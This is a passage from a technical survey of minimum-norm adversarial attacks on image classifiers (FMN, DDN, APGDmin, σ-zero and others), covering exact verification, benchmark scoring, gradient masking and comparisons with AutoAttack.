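- Final search: three forward passes look for a closer crossing on the line between the best adversarial example and the original input.
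- Restarts: new runs begin at a random point whose distance from the original input is half the size of the best perturbation so far.

FAB also accounts for the valid pixel range when it projects, whereas DeepFool projects first and clips the pixels afterwards. Croce and Hein prove that multiplying all scores by a positive constant does not change FAB's result. PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss lacks this property, because the gradient for a correctly classified input vanishes as the scores grow.

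FAB's main drawback is that it needs a gradient for every class. In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) timed it at about 84 milliseconds per forward pass on a CIFAR-10 network with ten classes, compared with 25 for their own attack. The gap is wider on a data set with 1,000 classes. A targeted version of FAB reduces the computation by trying one rival class at a time.

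### A radius that adapts: DDN and FMN

The third approach keeps PGD's projection but changes the budget at every step. Rony and colleagues introduced it for ℓ2 as the Decoupled Direction and Norm attack (DDN). Each iteration takes a gradient step that raises the cross-entropy loss, then rescales the whole perturbation to length ε. If the previous point had changed the label, ε shrinks by 5%; otherwise it grows by 5%.

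Starting from ε = 1, a hundred reductions of 5% bring the radius down to about 0.006, small enough to detect a change of one 8-bit step in a single pixel. Near the boundary, successes and failures tend to alternate. One reduction followed by one increase multiplies ε by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the radius still falls by 0.25% every two steps. When DDN was introduced, it came within 5% of the Carlini–Wagner attack's mean distance on digit images, using 100 gradient computations where Carlini–Wagner used 54,000.

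The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) of Pintor and colleagues extends the idea to the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. In the pseudocode below, m is the logit margin of the true label y, and size means the chosen norm.

```
FMN(x, y, K)
 1   δ = 0, ε = 0, best = none
 2   for k = 1, 2, ..., K:
 3       m = logit margin at x + δ,  g = gradient of m
 4       γ = ε-step size for iteration k
 5       if m ≥ 0 and best = none:
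 6           ε = size of δ + m / (dual norm of g)
 7       else if m ≥ 0:
 8           ε = ε × (1 + γ)
 9       else:
10           best = smaller of best and δ
11           ε = smaller of ε × (1 − γ) and size of best
12       α = δ-step size for iteration k
13       δ = δ − α × g / (ℓ2 norm of g)
14       δ = projection of δ into the budget ε
15       clip x + δ to the valid range
16   return x + best
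```

Lines 5 to 11 are the ε-step. Until the attack finds its first adversarial example, it sets ε to the perturbation's current size plus a one-step linear estimate of the remaining distance. This can bring ε close to the right value immediately, and the user does not have to choose a starting ε. After the first success, the right value is probably near the current one, so FMN changes ε by only a small percentage, decreasing it after a success and increasing it after a failure. After a success, line 11 also keeps ε no larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation found so far.

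Lines 12 to 15 are the δ-step, which is an ordinary PGD step with the current ε. It moves against the gradient of the margin to look for the most confident misclassification within distance ε of the input. DDN always rescales the perturbation to length ε, but FMN projects it back only if it is larger than ε. Pintor and colleagues argue that constant rescaling prevents the attack from exploring the space near the input, especially under norms that favour changes to a few pixels.

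Both step sizes decay along a cosine curve. For the ε-step,

γₖ = γ_K + ½(γ₀ − γ_K)(1 + cos(πk/K)),

so γ starts near γ₀, falls slowly at first, and reaches γ_K in the last iteration. With γ₀ = 0.05 and γ_K = 0.0001, ε changes by 5% per step at the beginning, about 2.5% halfway through, and a hundredth of a percent at the end. Large early changes find the right region, and small late ones keep the radius from swinging back and forth across the boundary. FMN returns the smallest successful perturbation it has seen, which need not be the last one. An input that the network already misclassifies gets a distance of zero.

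The next table follows FMN on the invented network A, where the true distance is 1. The values of γ are also invented, and much larger than usual to make the changes easy to see. We assume each δ-step is long enough to reach the edge of the budget.

| Iteration | Size of δ | Margin | Label changed? | Update of ε | New ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | no, no success yet | 0 + 3/2 | 1.5 |
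| 2 | 1.5 | −2.25 | yes | 1.5 × (1 − 0.3) | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.05 | −0.20 | yes | 1.05 × (1 − 0.2) | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.61 | no | 0.84 × (1 + 0.1) | 0.92 |

If the attack stopped here, it would return 1.05. DeepFool would have returned 1.53, because it stops after the first success. With a single input value, the attack only has to find how far to go. In an image, the δ-step also changes the direction of the perturbation while ε moves up and down around the distance to the boundary. A radius that failed earlier can therefore succeed later, and the estimate keeps falling until the perturbation reaches a local minimum.

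FMN can also start from an image of another class. It first runs ten steps of binary search along the line between the two images to find a point near the boundary, and then runs as usual. This helps when the scores around the original image are so flat that the first steps make no progress.

The results that Pintor and colleagues reported in 2021 predate most of the attacks FMN now competes with, but they still show how much the settings matter. On the digit network of Mądry and colleagues, FMN's median ℓ0 distance was 9 pixels when they chose the best of several settings for each image, and 33 when they used one setting for all images. FMN often came within 10% of its final value after 10 to 30 forward passes, but under ℓ1 it needed 363 on this network and 631 on another robust digit network. Under ℓ∞, its median distance on the first network was 0.339, slightly worse than the 0.330 of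 a rival attack that starts from another class and follows the boundary. Pintor and colleagues suspect that noisy gradients and flat regions around the images are the cause.

### What later solvers change

*HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) keeps FMN's adaptive radius but makes the loss, optimiser and step-size schedule interchangeable. FMN divides the gradient by its ℓ2 norm whatever norm it is minimising, so its steps are very small when measured in ℓ∞. For ℓ∞, HO-FMN uses the sign of the gradient instead, as PGD does. For each of 12 combinations of loss, optimiser and schedule, a statistical model proposes new settings based on the results so far, and after 32 trials HO-FMN keeps the settings with the smallest median distance.

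The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which divides the logit margin by a gap between two of the highest scores, usually gave smaller distances than the margin or cross-entropy. The division makes the loss nearly independent of the scale of the scores, so the same step size suits more networks. Plain gradient descent with DLR and cosine decay was the best combination on six of nine robust CIFAR-10 networks. This combination is close to the original FMN, so changing the loss is an easy improvement for anyone who does not want to tune the rest.

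Full tuning is slow. For a batch of 128 images and 200 steps, Mura and colleagues needed 263 seconds to tune one combination, compared with 7.5 seconds for a single attack. At that rate, tuning all 12 combinations would take about 53 minutes, and the best settings can differ from one network to the next. Their tests cover only ℓ∞.

ALMA, an augmented Lagrangian method for ℓ1 and ℓ2, also uses a penalty but removes the outer search over c. It adapts the penalty's weight to each image within a single run, raising it while the label stays the same and lowering it once the label has changed.

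PDPGD (primal-dual proximal gradient descent) updates the weight along with the perturbation at every step. It handles the norm in a separate proximal step, which finds a perturbation that is small but still close to the result of the gradient step. Under ℓ1, this step moves every change towards zero by the same amount and sets the smallest ones to exactly zero. The method therefore works even for norms whose gradients are of little use. PDGD, a variant for ℓ2, omits the proximal step.

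The ℓ0 size of a perturbation is the number of input values it changes. It jumps by 1 when a value changes at all, so its gradient can't guide an attack. σ-zero replaces this count with the sum of δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ) over all input values, where δᵢ is the change to value i and σ is a small constant. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.3 contributes 0.99 to the sum, while a change of 0.001 contributes only 0.001. σ-zero lowers this sum step by step by following its gradient, and sets the smallest changes to zero as it goes.

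*Converting a fixed-budget attack.* Self-adjusting PGD (APGD) did very well in the AttackBench comparison under ℓ1 and ℓ∞, but it needed an outer search over ε. APGDmin, which Scionis and colleagues introduced in 2026, adjusts ε during the run instead. It sets the initial ε from the one-step linear estimate. As in FMN, ε then shrinks towards the size of the best perturbation after a success and grows after a failure. When ε changes, the step size changes in proportion. At certain checkpoints, APGDmin halves the step size and continues from the best adversarial example found so far. Under ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the rest of APGD stays the same. The ℓ1 version keeps APGD's special updates, which change only some of the pixels at each step, and projects exactly onto the set of perturbations that satisfy both the budget and the valid range.

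### Which attack suits which norm

The most recent broad comparison, also by Scionis and colleagues, tests seven solvers on 30 robust CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. Each solver ran for up to 500 steps, or 1,000 forward and backward passes, mostly with default settings. For each norm, a selection procedure then divided a limited number of passes among the solvers to minimize the smallest distance found for each image.

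The best way to divide 4,000 passes per image among the solvers depended strongly on the norm. Under ℓ0, σ-zero received 3,200, most of them for restarts, and PDPGD and FMN shared the rest. Under ℓ1, APGDmin received 2,900. Under ℓ∞, it received 3,200, and a single run of FMN used the other 800. No solver dominated under ℓ2: APGDmin received 1,600 passes, PDGD 1,400 and ALMA 1,000. DDN and FMN received none under ℓ2, even when the total rose to 12,000.

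This does not prove that DDN and FMN are weak under ℓ2. The procedure scores an attack by what it adds to the others, so a good attack that finds much the same perturbations as ALMA scores nothing. Three of the researchers who ran the comparison also developed FMN, and APGDmin was new in the same paper, so independent tests would be welcome. The comparison also used only networks trained for robustness. A faster attack may do just as well on networks with standard training, where gradients tend to be more informative.

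For a first measurement, σ-zero is the natural choice under ℓ0 and APGDmin under ℓ1 and ℓ∞, each with a few restarts. APGDmin should run with both cross-entropy and DLR, since the procedure divided its passes between the two losses. Under ℓ2, it makes sense to run both ALMA and PDGD and keep the smaller distance for each image. When many measurements are needed, DDN or FMN with 100 steps is an option that takes less compute, as long as a longer run on some of the images gives similar results.

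| Attack | Supported norms | Norms for which the 2026 procedure chose it | Typical number of steps | Restarts | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | ℓ0 | ℓ0 | 500 | needed for best results | works for one norm only |
| APGDmin | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | 500 | needed for best results | new, with no independent tests yet |
| PDPGD (PDGD for ℓ2) | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | all four | 500 | helpful | chosen under ℓ∞ only with 12,000 passes |
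| ALMA | ℓ1, ℓ2 | ℓ2 | 500 | none; can target several classes instead | added nothing to the others under ℓ1 |
| FMN | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ∞ | 100 to 1,000 | helpful on robust networks | depends on its settings; flat regions slow it down |
| HO-FMN | tested for ℓ∞ | not in the comparison | 200 per run | not used in its tests | needs 32 trial runs per combination, for each network |
| DDN | ℓ2 | none | 100 to 1,000 | none | works for one norm only |
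| FAB | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | not in the comparison | 500 | helpful | slow with many classes |
| DeepFool | ℓ2, ℓ∞ | not in the comparison | under 100 | none | stops at the first success; can overestimate severalfold |
| Carlini–Wagner | ℓ0, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | not in the comparison | up to 9 × 10,000 | none, but repeats the run for each c | very slow |

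## Checking how close the estimate is to the true minimum

A weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is, and one cannot detect the error from the estimated distance alone. DeepFool's distances looked plausible until other attacks found much smaller ones, and even these may be too large. One can check an estimate against the exact distance on a small network, the smallest distance found by a pool of attacks, or a proven lower bound.

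### Computing exact distances

A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it can always either find a perturbation of size at most ε that changes the label or prove that none exists. Bisection over ε with such a verifier gives the minimum distance to any desired precision. Bisection with PGD can overestimate this distance, because PGD can fail to find a perturbation that exists.

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) ran this search with Reluplex, a verifier by Katz and colleagues. The search starts with the interval from zero to the distance that the Carlini–Wagner attack found, and halves it until it is narrower than 0.001. Because Reluplex originally handled only ℓ∞, they added ℓ1 using the identity |z| = ReLU(2z) − z, which lets extra ReLUs compute the size of the perturbation. A digit image needs 784 extra ReLUs, one per pixel,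 which slows the search.

Another option is to minimise the distance directly. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, do this with a verifier called MIPVerify. It describes the network by linear constraints and variables that can only be 0 or 1. Suppose a ReLU computes y = max(z, 0), and z is known to lie between l and u. The program gives it a variable a, equal to 0 or 1, and four constraints:

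y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

With l = −2 and u = 3, a = 0 forces y = 0, and a = 1 forces y = z. A solver then looks for the smallest perturbation that satisfies all the constraints and changes the label. MarabouOpt (Strong and colleagues, 2023) also builds the minimisation into the verifier instead of calling the verifier repeatedly.

A ReLU is stable if its input is always positive or always negative in the region searched, and a stable ReLU needs no 0–1 variable. Running time therefore depends mainly on the number of unstable ReLUs, and *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives MIPVerify's complexity as exponential in that number. Tjeng and colleagues checked two networks with 4,804 ReLUs each at ε = 0.1. One had about 121 possibly unstable ReLUs per image and took 3.5 seconds, while the other had 546 and took 136 seconds.

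MIPVerify found minimum distances 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. When checking robustness at a single ε, it also handled a CIFAR-10 network with more than 100,000 ReLUs, reaching its time limit on only 0.31% of the images. However, that network was trained to optimise a provable bound and classified only 27% of unperturbed images correctly, so the result is weak evidence that MIPVerify would work on ordinary networks of the same size.

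Even an exact answer depends on the computer's arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) tests verifiers on networks with hidden behaviour that depends on numerical precision. For some of these, MIPVerify wrongly certified a robust accuracy of 97%. Ordinary networks don't have such behaviour built in, but a proof that assumes idealised arithmetic still does not strictly guarantee how the running program behaves.

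### How far attacks were from the exact distance

Carlini and colleagues tested the Carlini–Wagner attack on a digit network with fewer than 100 hidden units and on an adversarially trained copy. For each of ten images, they tried to make the network predict each of the nine other digits, which gave 90 searches per network and norm. The table covers only the searches that finished before the time limit. The last column averages the improvement over individual searches, so it differs from the improvement in the mean.

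| Training | Norm | Finished searches | Mean distance, attack | Mean distance, exact | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial | ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Standard | ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarial | ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Many searches had errors much larger than the average, with the exact distance 30% or 40% shorter than the attack's, because gradient descent had stopped at a local minimum. The attack found the exact solution when given a small first step towards it, but random first steps did not help much, so adding restarts does not reliably remove the error.

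When the attack did badly for one target digit, it also often did badly for other targets from the same image. For one image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the exact distances were between 21% and 47% shorter than those the attack found. Agreement between runs with different target classes is therefore weak evidence that any of them is close to the minimum.

The attack was still good enough to compare the two networks. On the 35 ℓ∞ searches that finished for both, adversarial training raised the mean exact distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The mean distance found by the attack rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. The two factors are close because an error that is similar on both networks nearly cancels in the ratio. In seven of the 35 cases, adversarial training reduced the exact distance, by 12.8% on average.

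The check used only ten images, and the searches that finished were not typical. On the standard network under ℓ∞, the attack's mean distance was 0.042 for the finished searches and 0.063 for all 90, so most of the unfinished searches were for cases with longer distances.

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, ran a much larger comparison under ℓ∞. They trained nine small networks on digits and nine on CIFAR-10, with roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters each, and ran MIPVerify on more than 2,200 images per data set to compute exact minimum distances. For each image, they also kept the smallest distance found by six attacks and random noise. The next table shows how far the mean of these smallest distances exceeded the exact mean, averaged over the networks.

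| Method | Overestimate, digits | Overestimate, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, with a search over ε | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Brendel–Bethge | 18.5% | 509% |
| FGSM, with a search over ε | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| Whole pool | 4.1% | 2.2% |

No single attack came close to the pool on both data sets. An attack that does poorly on average can still be worth keeping in the pool. With faster settings, the Brendel–Bethge attack, which follows the decision boundary from a point in another class, overestimated CIFAR-10 distances by 51% on its own. Yet removing it raised the pool's error from 2.0% to 4.1%, evidently because it did well on images where the others did badly.

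The pool's error was also consistent. On average, a straight line fitted to the pool's distances explained over 99% of the variation in the exact distances. Marro and Lombardi point out that an attack which always overestimates by 10% is as useful as an exact one, because one can correct for it.

They tested such corrections on images not used in the fitting. A cautious correction was set so that only 1% of exact distances should fall below the corrected value. The actual share was between 0.9% and 1.3% in 35 of 36 tests and 4.1% in the other. The corrected value is a statistical estimate and does not guarantee a lower bound for any one image.

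For all six architectures, the pool overestimated the minimum distance more after adversarial training than after standard training. The gap was largest on a digit network, where the overestimate was 8.8% after adversarial training and 4.5% after standard training. A comparison based on attacks alone therefore slightly exaggerates the benefit of adversarial training. The exaggeration is too small to explain a fourfold increase in distance, but it could account for a difference of a few per cent.

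These figures also leave out the hardest cases for the solver. Marro and Lombardi excluded images for which MIPVerify had not proved the optimum, on average 12% of the digits and 16% of the CIFAR-10 images, and 44% for one CIFAR-10 network. The attacks may have done worse on these images, but how much worse is unknown.

Errors in distance also cause errors in robust accuracy. For one digit-classification network, Tjeng and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 60.8% with PGD at ε = 0.4, whereas the exact value was 51.0%. For a network with the same architecture, trained and tested at ε = 0.1, PGD gave 95.9% and the exact value was 95.6%. PGD was most likely to miss an adversarial example when the minimum distance was close to ε. The error in robust accuracy should therefore be largest when many inputs have minimum distances close to ε.

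### Scoring attacks against a pool

Computing the exact minimum distance is infeasible for most networks in use. The usual substitute is to run many attacks on each input and keep the smallest distance found. Plotting the share of inputs whose smallest distance exceeds each ε gives the best available robustness curve. An attack is good if its own curve lies close to this one.

Cinà and colleagues turned this comparison into the score behind AttackBench, which Scionis and colleagues call the Attack Optimality Index. For one attack on one network, it is

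index = (ρ(0)·ε₀ − A) / (ρ(0)·ε₀ − A*).

Here ρ(0) is the accuracy on unperturbed inputs, and ε₀ is the budget at which the best curve reaches zero. A is the area under the attack's curve from 0 to ε₀, and A* is the area under the best curve. The index is 1 if the two curves coincide and 0 if the attack finds no adversarial examples below ε₀. AttackBench averages the index over several networks and reports it as a percentage.

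The area is the average estimated distance, counting every distance above ε₀ as ε₀ and every misclassified input as zero. An invented example has five inputs, one of them misclassified, with distances in units of 1/255.

| Input | Attack A | Attack B | Best of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (misclassified) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Area up to ε₀ = 8 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

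The accuracy is 0.8, so ρ(0)·ε₀ = 6.4. Attack A scores (6.4 − 4.2)/(6.4 − 3.8) = 0.85 and attack B scores (6.4 − 4.6)/(6.4 − 3.8) = 0.69.

In the example, attack A overestimates the distance of input 5 by half, but this doesn't lower its score because the area stops at 8. A single very robust input also raises all the scores. If the distances for input 5 were 120 and 80 instead of 12 and 8, attack A would score 0.99 and attack B 0.98, with no improvement on the other inputs. The index is therefore better for ranking attacks on one set of inputs than for judging how large their errors are.

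AttackBench tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. On CIFAR-10, the highest scores were 98.4 under ℓ0 (σ-zero), 93.2 under ℓ1 (PDPGD) and 92.9 under ℓ2 (DDN). No attack reached 100 under any norm. Under ℓ2, the five best attacks scored within about two points of one another and well short of 100, so it makes sense to combine them.

An attack's score depended as much on its code as on its algorithm. On ImageNet, the original program for self-adjusting PGD scored 36.2 under ℓ2 and 39.1 under ℓ∞, while another library's version scored 95.9 and 97.0. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original used the cross-entropy loss and the other used the DLR loss. They also found programs that crashed, including a version of DeepFool that failed on a batch if one label was out of range.

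The method's main limit is that the best curve is built from the same attacks being evaluated. If they all miss a nearby adversarial example, the best of them still scores close to 100. This can easily happen, because AttackBench includes only gradient-based attacks, and a network with misleading gradients can make them all fail. The score can therefore prove that an attack is weak, but not that its distances are near the minimum.

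### Proven lower bounds

A certified lower bound, which does not depend on any attack, limits how far an estimate can be above the true minimum. If a verifier rules out adversarial perturbations up to size 0.05 and an attack finds one of size 0.08, the attack overestimates the minimum distance by at most 60%. If the two numbers are far apart, the lower bound could be too small or the attack's estimate too large.

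Complete verifiers often take too long, so many lower bounds come from incomplete ones. These compute a set of outputs that contains every reachable output and usually some unreachable ones. If no output in the set changes the label, the lower bound holds; otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

A tiny invented network shows how much this can lose. It has one unbounded input and the logit margin

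m(δ) = 2 + ReLU(2 + δ) − 2·ReLU(1 + δ).

The margin is 2 at δ = 0 and first reaches zero at δ = 2, so the minimum distance is 2. Interval arithmetic, one of the simplest methods, bounds each ReLU separately. For changes up to a size r below 2, the first ReLU is at least 2 − r and the second is at most 1 + r, so the margin is at least 2 − 3r. This bound guarantees the label only up to r = 2/3, a third of the true distance. It is loose because it combines the lowest value of the first ReLU, which occurs at δ = −r, with the highest value of the second, which occurs at δ = r.

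Better methods keep track of some of these dependencies, but their bounds can still be far below the true distance. Tjeng and colleagues averaged distances to a chosen class over 100 digit images. Under ℓ∞, the best bound from the incomplete verifiers was less than half the exact distance, and the gap grew with depth. Such bounds tend to be weak on networks that were not trained for the verifier being used, so a low certified bound is not evidence that a network is fragile.

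CLEVER, a well-known robustness score, estimates a lower bound without proving it. The underlying argument is valid. If the gradient of the margin never exceeds size K (in the dual norm) within some radius R of the input, the margin falls by at most K per unit of distance there. The label therefore cannot change within a distance of m/K, or R if that is smaller, where m is the margin at the input. Certifying this requires a proof that K bounds the gradient's size everywhere within that radius.

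CLEVER instead measures the gradient at random points and estimates K from the largest values in each batch, using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. The sample can miss a small region where the gradient is much larger. Suppose the margin is 2 and the gradient has size 1 at every sampled point, so the estimated distance is 2. If the margin in one direction falls at a rate of 1 up to distance 0.50 and at a rate of 40 between 0.50 and 0.55, it reaches zero at about 0.54. When the input has hundreds of pixels, random points are unlikely to land in such a region. CLEVER's estimate can therefore be larger than the minimum distance, so it is not a guaranteed lower bound. It is not an upper bound either, because it comes with no adversarial example.

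### Gradient masking

Gradient masking makes a network's gradients useless to an attack without moving the decision boundary farther away. For example, a network might round each pixel to one of a few levels before processing it. A tiny change to a pixel then usually doesn't affect the scores, so the gradient is zero and a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow. But a slightly larger change can still alter the label.

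The problem was common among early defences. Carlini and colleagues cite Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), whose *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* broke seven defences that a single conference, ICLR 2018, had accepted. Several signs suggest that gradients are misleading an attack:

- The estimated distances keep falling as the number of steps or restarts grows. This shows that the search has not converged, though a poor step size can have the same effect.
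- An attack that uses no gradients finds smaller perturbations. It has less information, so it should normally do worse. PGD under ℓ2 failed in this way on the digit network of Mądry and colleagues.
- Some runs fail even with no limit on the perturbation's size, although inputs with other labels exist.
- A single large step succeeds more often than many small ones, which suggests that the gradient near the input points the wrong way.

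None of these signs proves masking, because faulty code can produce several of them. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) distinguishes between failures caused by the shape of the network's loss and failures of the attack's own optimisation. One of its indicators flags inputs where an attack succeeded at an earlier step but returned its last point instead. The PGD implementations in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) had this fault, so it is worth ruling out before blaming the network.

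If the warning signs remain, it can help to use a loss that does not flatten out when the scores are large, replace a rounding step with a smooth function when computing gradients, or start from an image of another class. The absence of warning signs does not prove that the estimate is close to the minimum. Carlini and Wagner's attack worked normally on the small digit networks but still missed the minimum by 30% or more in many searches.

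### A checklist

1. Run the attack on a linear classifier and compare its distances with the exact formula. This catches errors in the norm, the step size or the valid range.
2. Pass every returned input through the network again. Confirm that its label has changed and its pixels are valid, and recompute the size of the perturbation from the stored input.
3. Remove the limit on the perturbation's size, and look into every input whose label still does not change.
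4. On a few hundred inputs, double the number of steps and then the number of restarts. Report how far the median falls and what share of the distances falls by more than 5%.
5. Run at least two attacks that work differently, along with one that uses no gradients, and keep the smallest distance for each input.
6. Train a small network with the same method and compare the attacks with a complete verifier. Do this separately for standard and adversarial training, since the errors can differ.
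7. Where a verifier is fast enough, report its lower bound next to the estimated distance. Do not list a CLEVER score as certified.
8. Report how many inputs the verifier failed to settle, and compare their estimated distances with those of the inputs it solved.

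## Choosing between minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks

The distances from a minimum-norm attack are more informative than the yes-or-no results of a fixed-budget attack. But a fixed-budget attack can suit tasks that need results at only one ε, or that need an adversarial example well beyond the decision boundary.

### From distances to a robustness curve

Take N inputs with known true labels, and give every misclassified input a distance of zero. The network classifies an input correctly under all perturbations up to size ε only if its minimum distance exceeds ε. Robust accuracy is therefore

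ρ(ε) = (number of inputs with d(x) > ε) / N.

The robustness curve plots ρ against ε. It starts at the network's ordinary accuracy and falls by 1/N at the distance of each correctly classified input. An attack can overestimate these distances but never underestimate them, so its curve lies on or above the true one.

A fixed-budget run gives one point on this curve, and the size of the perturbation it returns is a poor substitute for the distance to the decision boundary. In Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's network for ships and planes, minimising the loss for the label "plane" within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 led to a point at distance 0.494, although they found a change of label at 0.178. Another image was 2.14 from the nearest boundary point they found, and a search within 0.5 could only have failed.

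Testing at a single perturbation budget can hide differences in robustness between networks. In an invented example, two networks classify the same five inputs correctly. The distances to the nearest adversarial examples, in units of 1/255, are 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 for network A and 1, 1, 6, 6, 6 for network B.

| ε (in 1/255) | Robust accuracy of A | Robust accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
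| 2 | 100% | 60% |
| 4 | 0% | 60% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% |

Network A is more robust at ε = 2, and network B is more robust at ε = 4. The mean distance is 3 for A and 4 for B. Ranking by the mean therefore puts B first, without showing that two of its inputs are fragile.

### Rankings that change with ε

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found such reversals in small CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture but different training. They plot the share of errors, so their curves rise with ε. The table shows their ℓ∞ results converted to robust accuracy.

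| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Adversarial, with a term that enlarges margins | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Minimising a provable bound on the loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Enlarging ℓ1 and ℓ∞ margins together | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training is the best of the four robust methods at 1/255 and the worst at 8/255. These figures come from PGD, so some may be too high, but attack errors alone are unlikely to explain the 19-point gap at 8/255. Risse and colleagues also prove that, for any two disjoint sets of budgets, there are data and two classifiers for which one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second.

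A curve can also show that a training method has adapted to one ε. For two networks trained at ε = 0.1, one on handwritten digits and one on pictures of clothing, the slope of the curve changed at about 0.1. This could mean that training had moved the boundary just beyond the tested budget for many images without adding much robustness to larger perturbations. A test at 0.1 alone would not reveal this change in slope. Still, 12 of the 22 robustness papers that Risse and colleagues surveyed, from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, reported only one ε.

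### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The usual fixed-budget test is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It runs four attacks in turn, all at the same ε:

1. self-adjusting PGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps;
2. self-adjusting PGD with the DLR loss, aimed at nine other classes in turn;
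3. the targeted version of FAB, also aimed at nine classes;
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients and queries the network up to 5,000 times.

AutoAttack runs each of its attacks only on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. FAB is a minimum-norm attack, but here it counts as successful only if its perturbation is no larger than ε. The user has no step sizes to choose, which removes a common source of weak evaluations. On more than 50 networks from 35 papers, AutoAttack almost always gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 networks it was more than ten percentage points lower. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

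RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The budget is 8/255 under ℓ∞ or 0.5 under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 under ℓ∞ on ImageNet (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020, *RobustBench*). The leaderboard excludes networks with zero gradients, random outputs or an optimisation loop inside the forward pass, because these features often make attacks fail without making the network much more robust. It also lists a network's robust accuracy under other attacks when that is lower. In the 2021 version, the leading CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 66.58% under AutoAttack, and 66.56% after the network's developers added another attack.

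### Minimum-norm ensembles compared with AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues tested whether combinations of minimum-norm attacks could replace AutoAttack. They used 17 of their 30 networks (20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet) to build the combinations and the other 13 to test them, with 1,000 images for each network and norm.

The selection procedure starts with no attacks. At each step, it gives one attack more forward and backward passes, choosing the increase that most improves the attack optimality index (closeness to the best curve of the whole pool) per added pass. It records the ensemble at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. Average scores on the 13 held-out networks were within 0.4 points of those on the 17 used to build the ensemble, so the choice of attacks carried over well to new networks.

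AutoAttack doesn't return minimum distances, so Scionis and colleagues approximated its curve by running it at ten budgets for each network and joining the results with straight lines. Nine of the budgets were percentiles of the distances their own pool had found, and the tenth was the usual ε. The table compares AutoAttack with the 12,000-pass ensembles on the held-out networks. The last two columns count the networks on which the ensemble did at least as well.

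| Norm | Mean index, AutoAttack | Mean index, ensemble | Whole curve | Usual ε only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8 | 98.9 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 97.1 | 99.6 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2 | 99.6 | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The result is strongest under ℓ2, where the 4,000-pass ensemble already matched or beat AutoAttack's curve on 12 of the 13 networks. It also holds at AutoAttack's own budget. For one ImageNet network at ε = 3, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 20.3%, while the largest ensemble reduced it to 15.5%.

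Under ℓ∞, the case for replacing AutoAttack is weak. At the usual ε, AutoAttack found more adversarial examples on eight of the 13 networks, though the difference was never more than 0.9 points. The ensembles' lead over the whole curve is only about 0.3 points on average, and part of it could come from the straight lines drawn between AutoAttack's measured points, which make AutoAttack look weaker than it is wherever the real curve lies below them. The counts at the usual ε are more reliable because they involve no interpolation, but they favour AutoAttack because the ensembles were chosen for their performance over whole curves.

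The researchers also had a stake in the result. Some of them helped develop σ-zero and the index that scores the attacks, as well as FMN and APGDmin. Their pool contains only gradient-based attacks, and they acknowledge that it can't properly evaluate networks with masked gradients, for which AutoAttack at least includes the gradient-free Square Attack.

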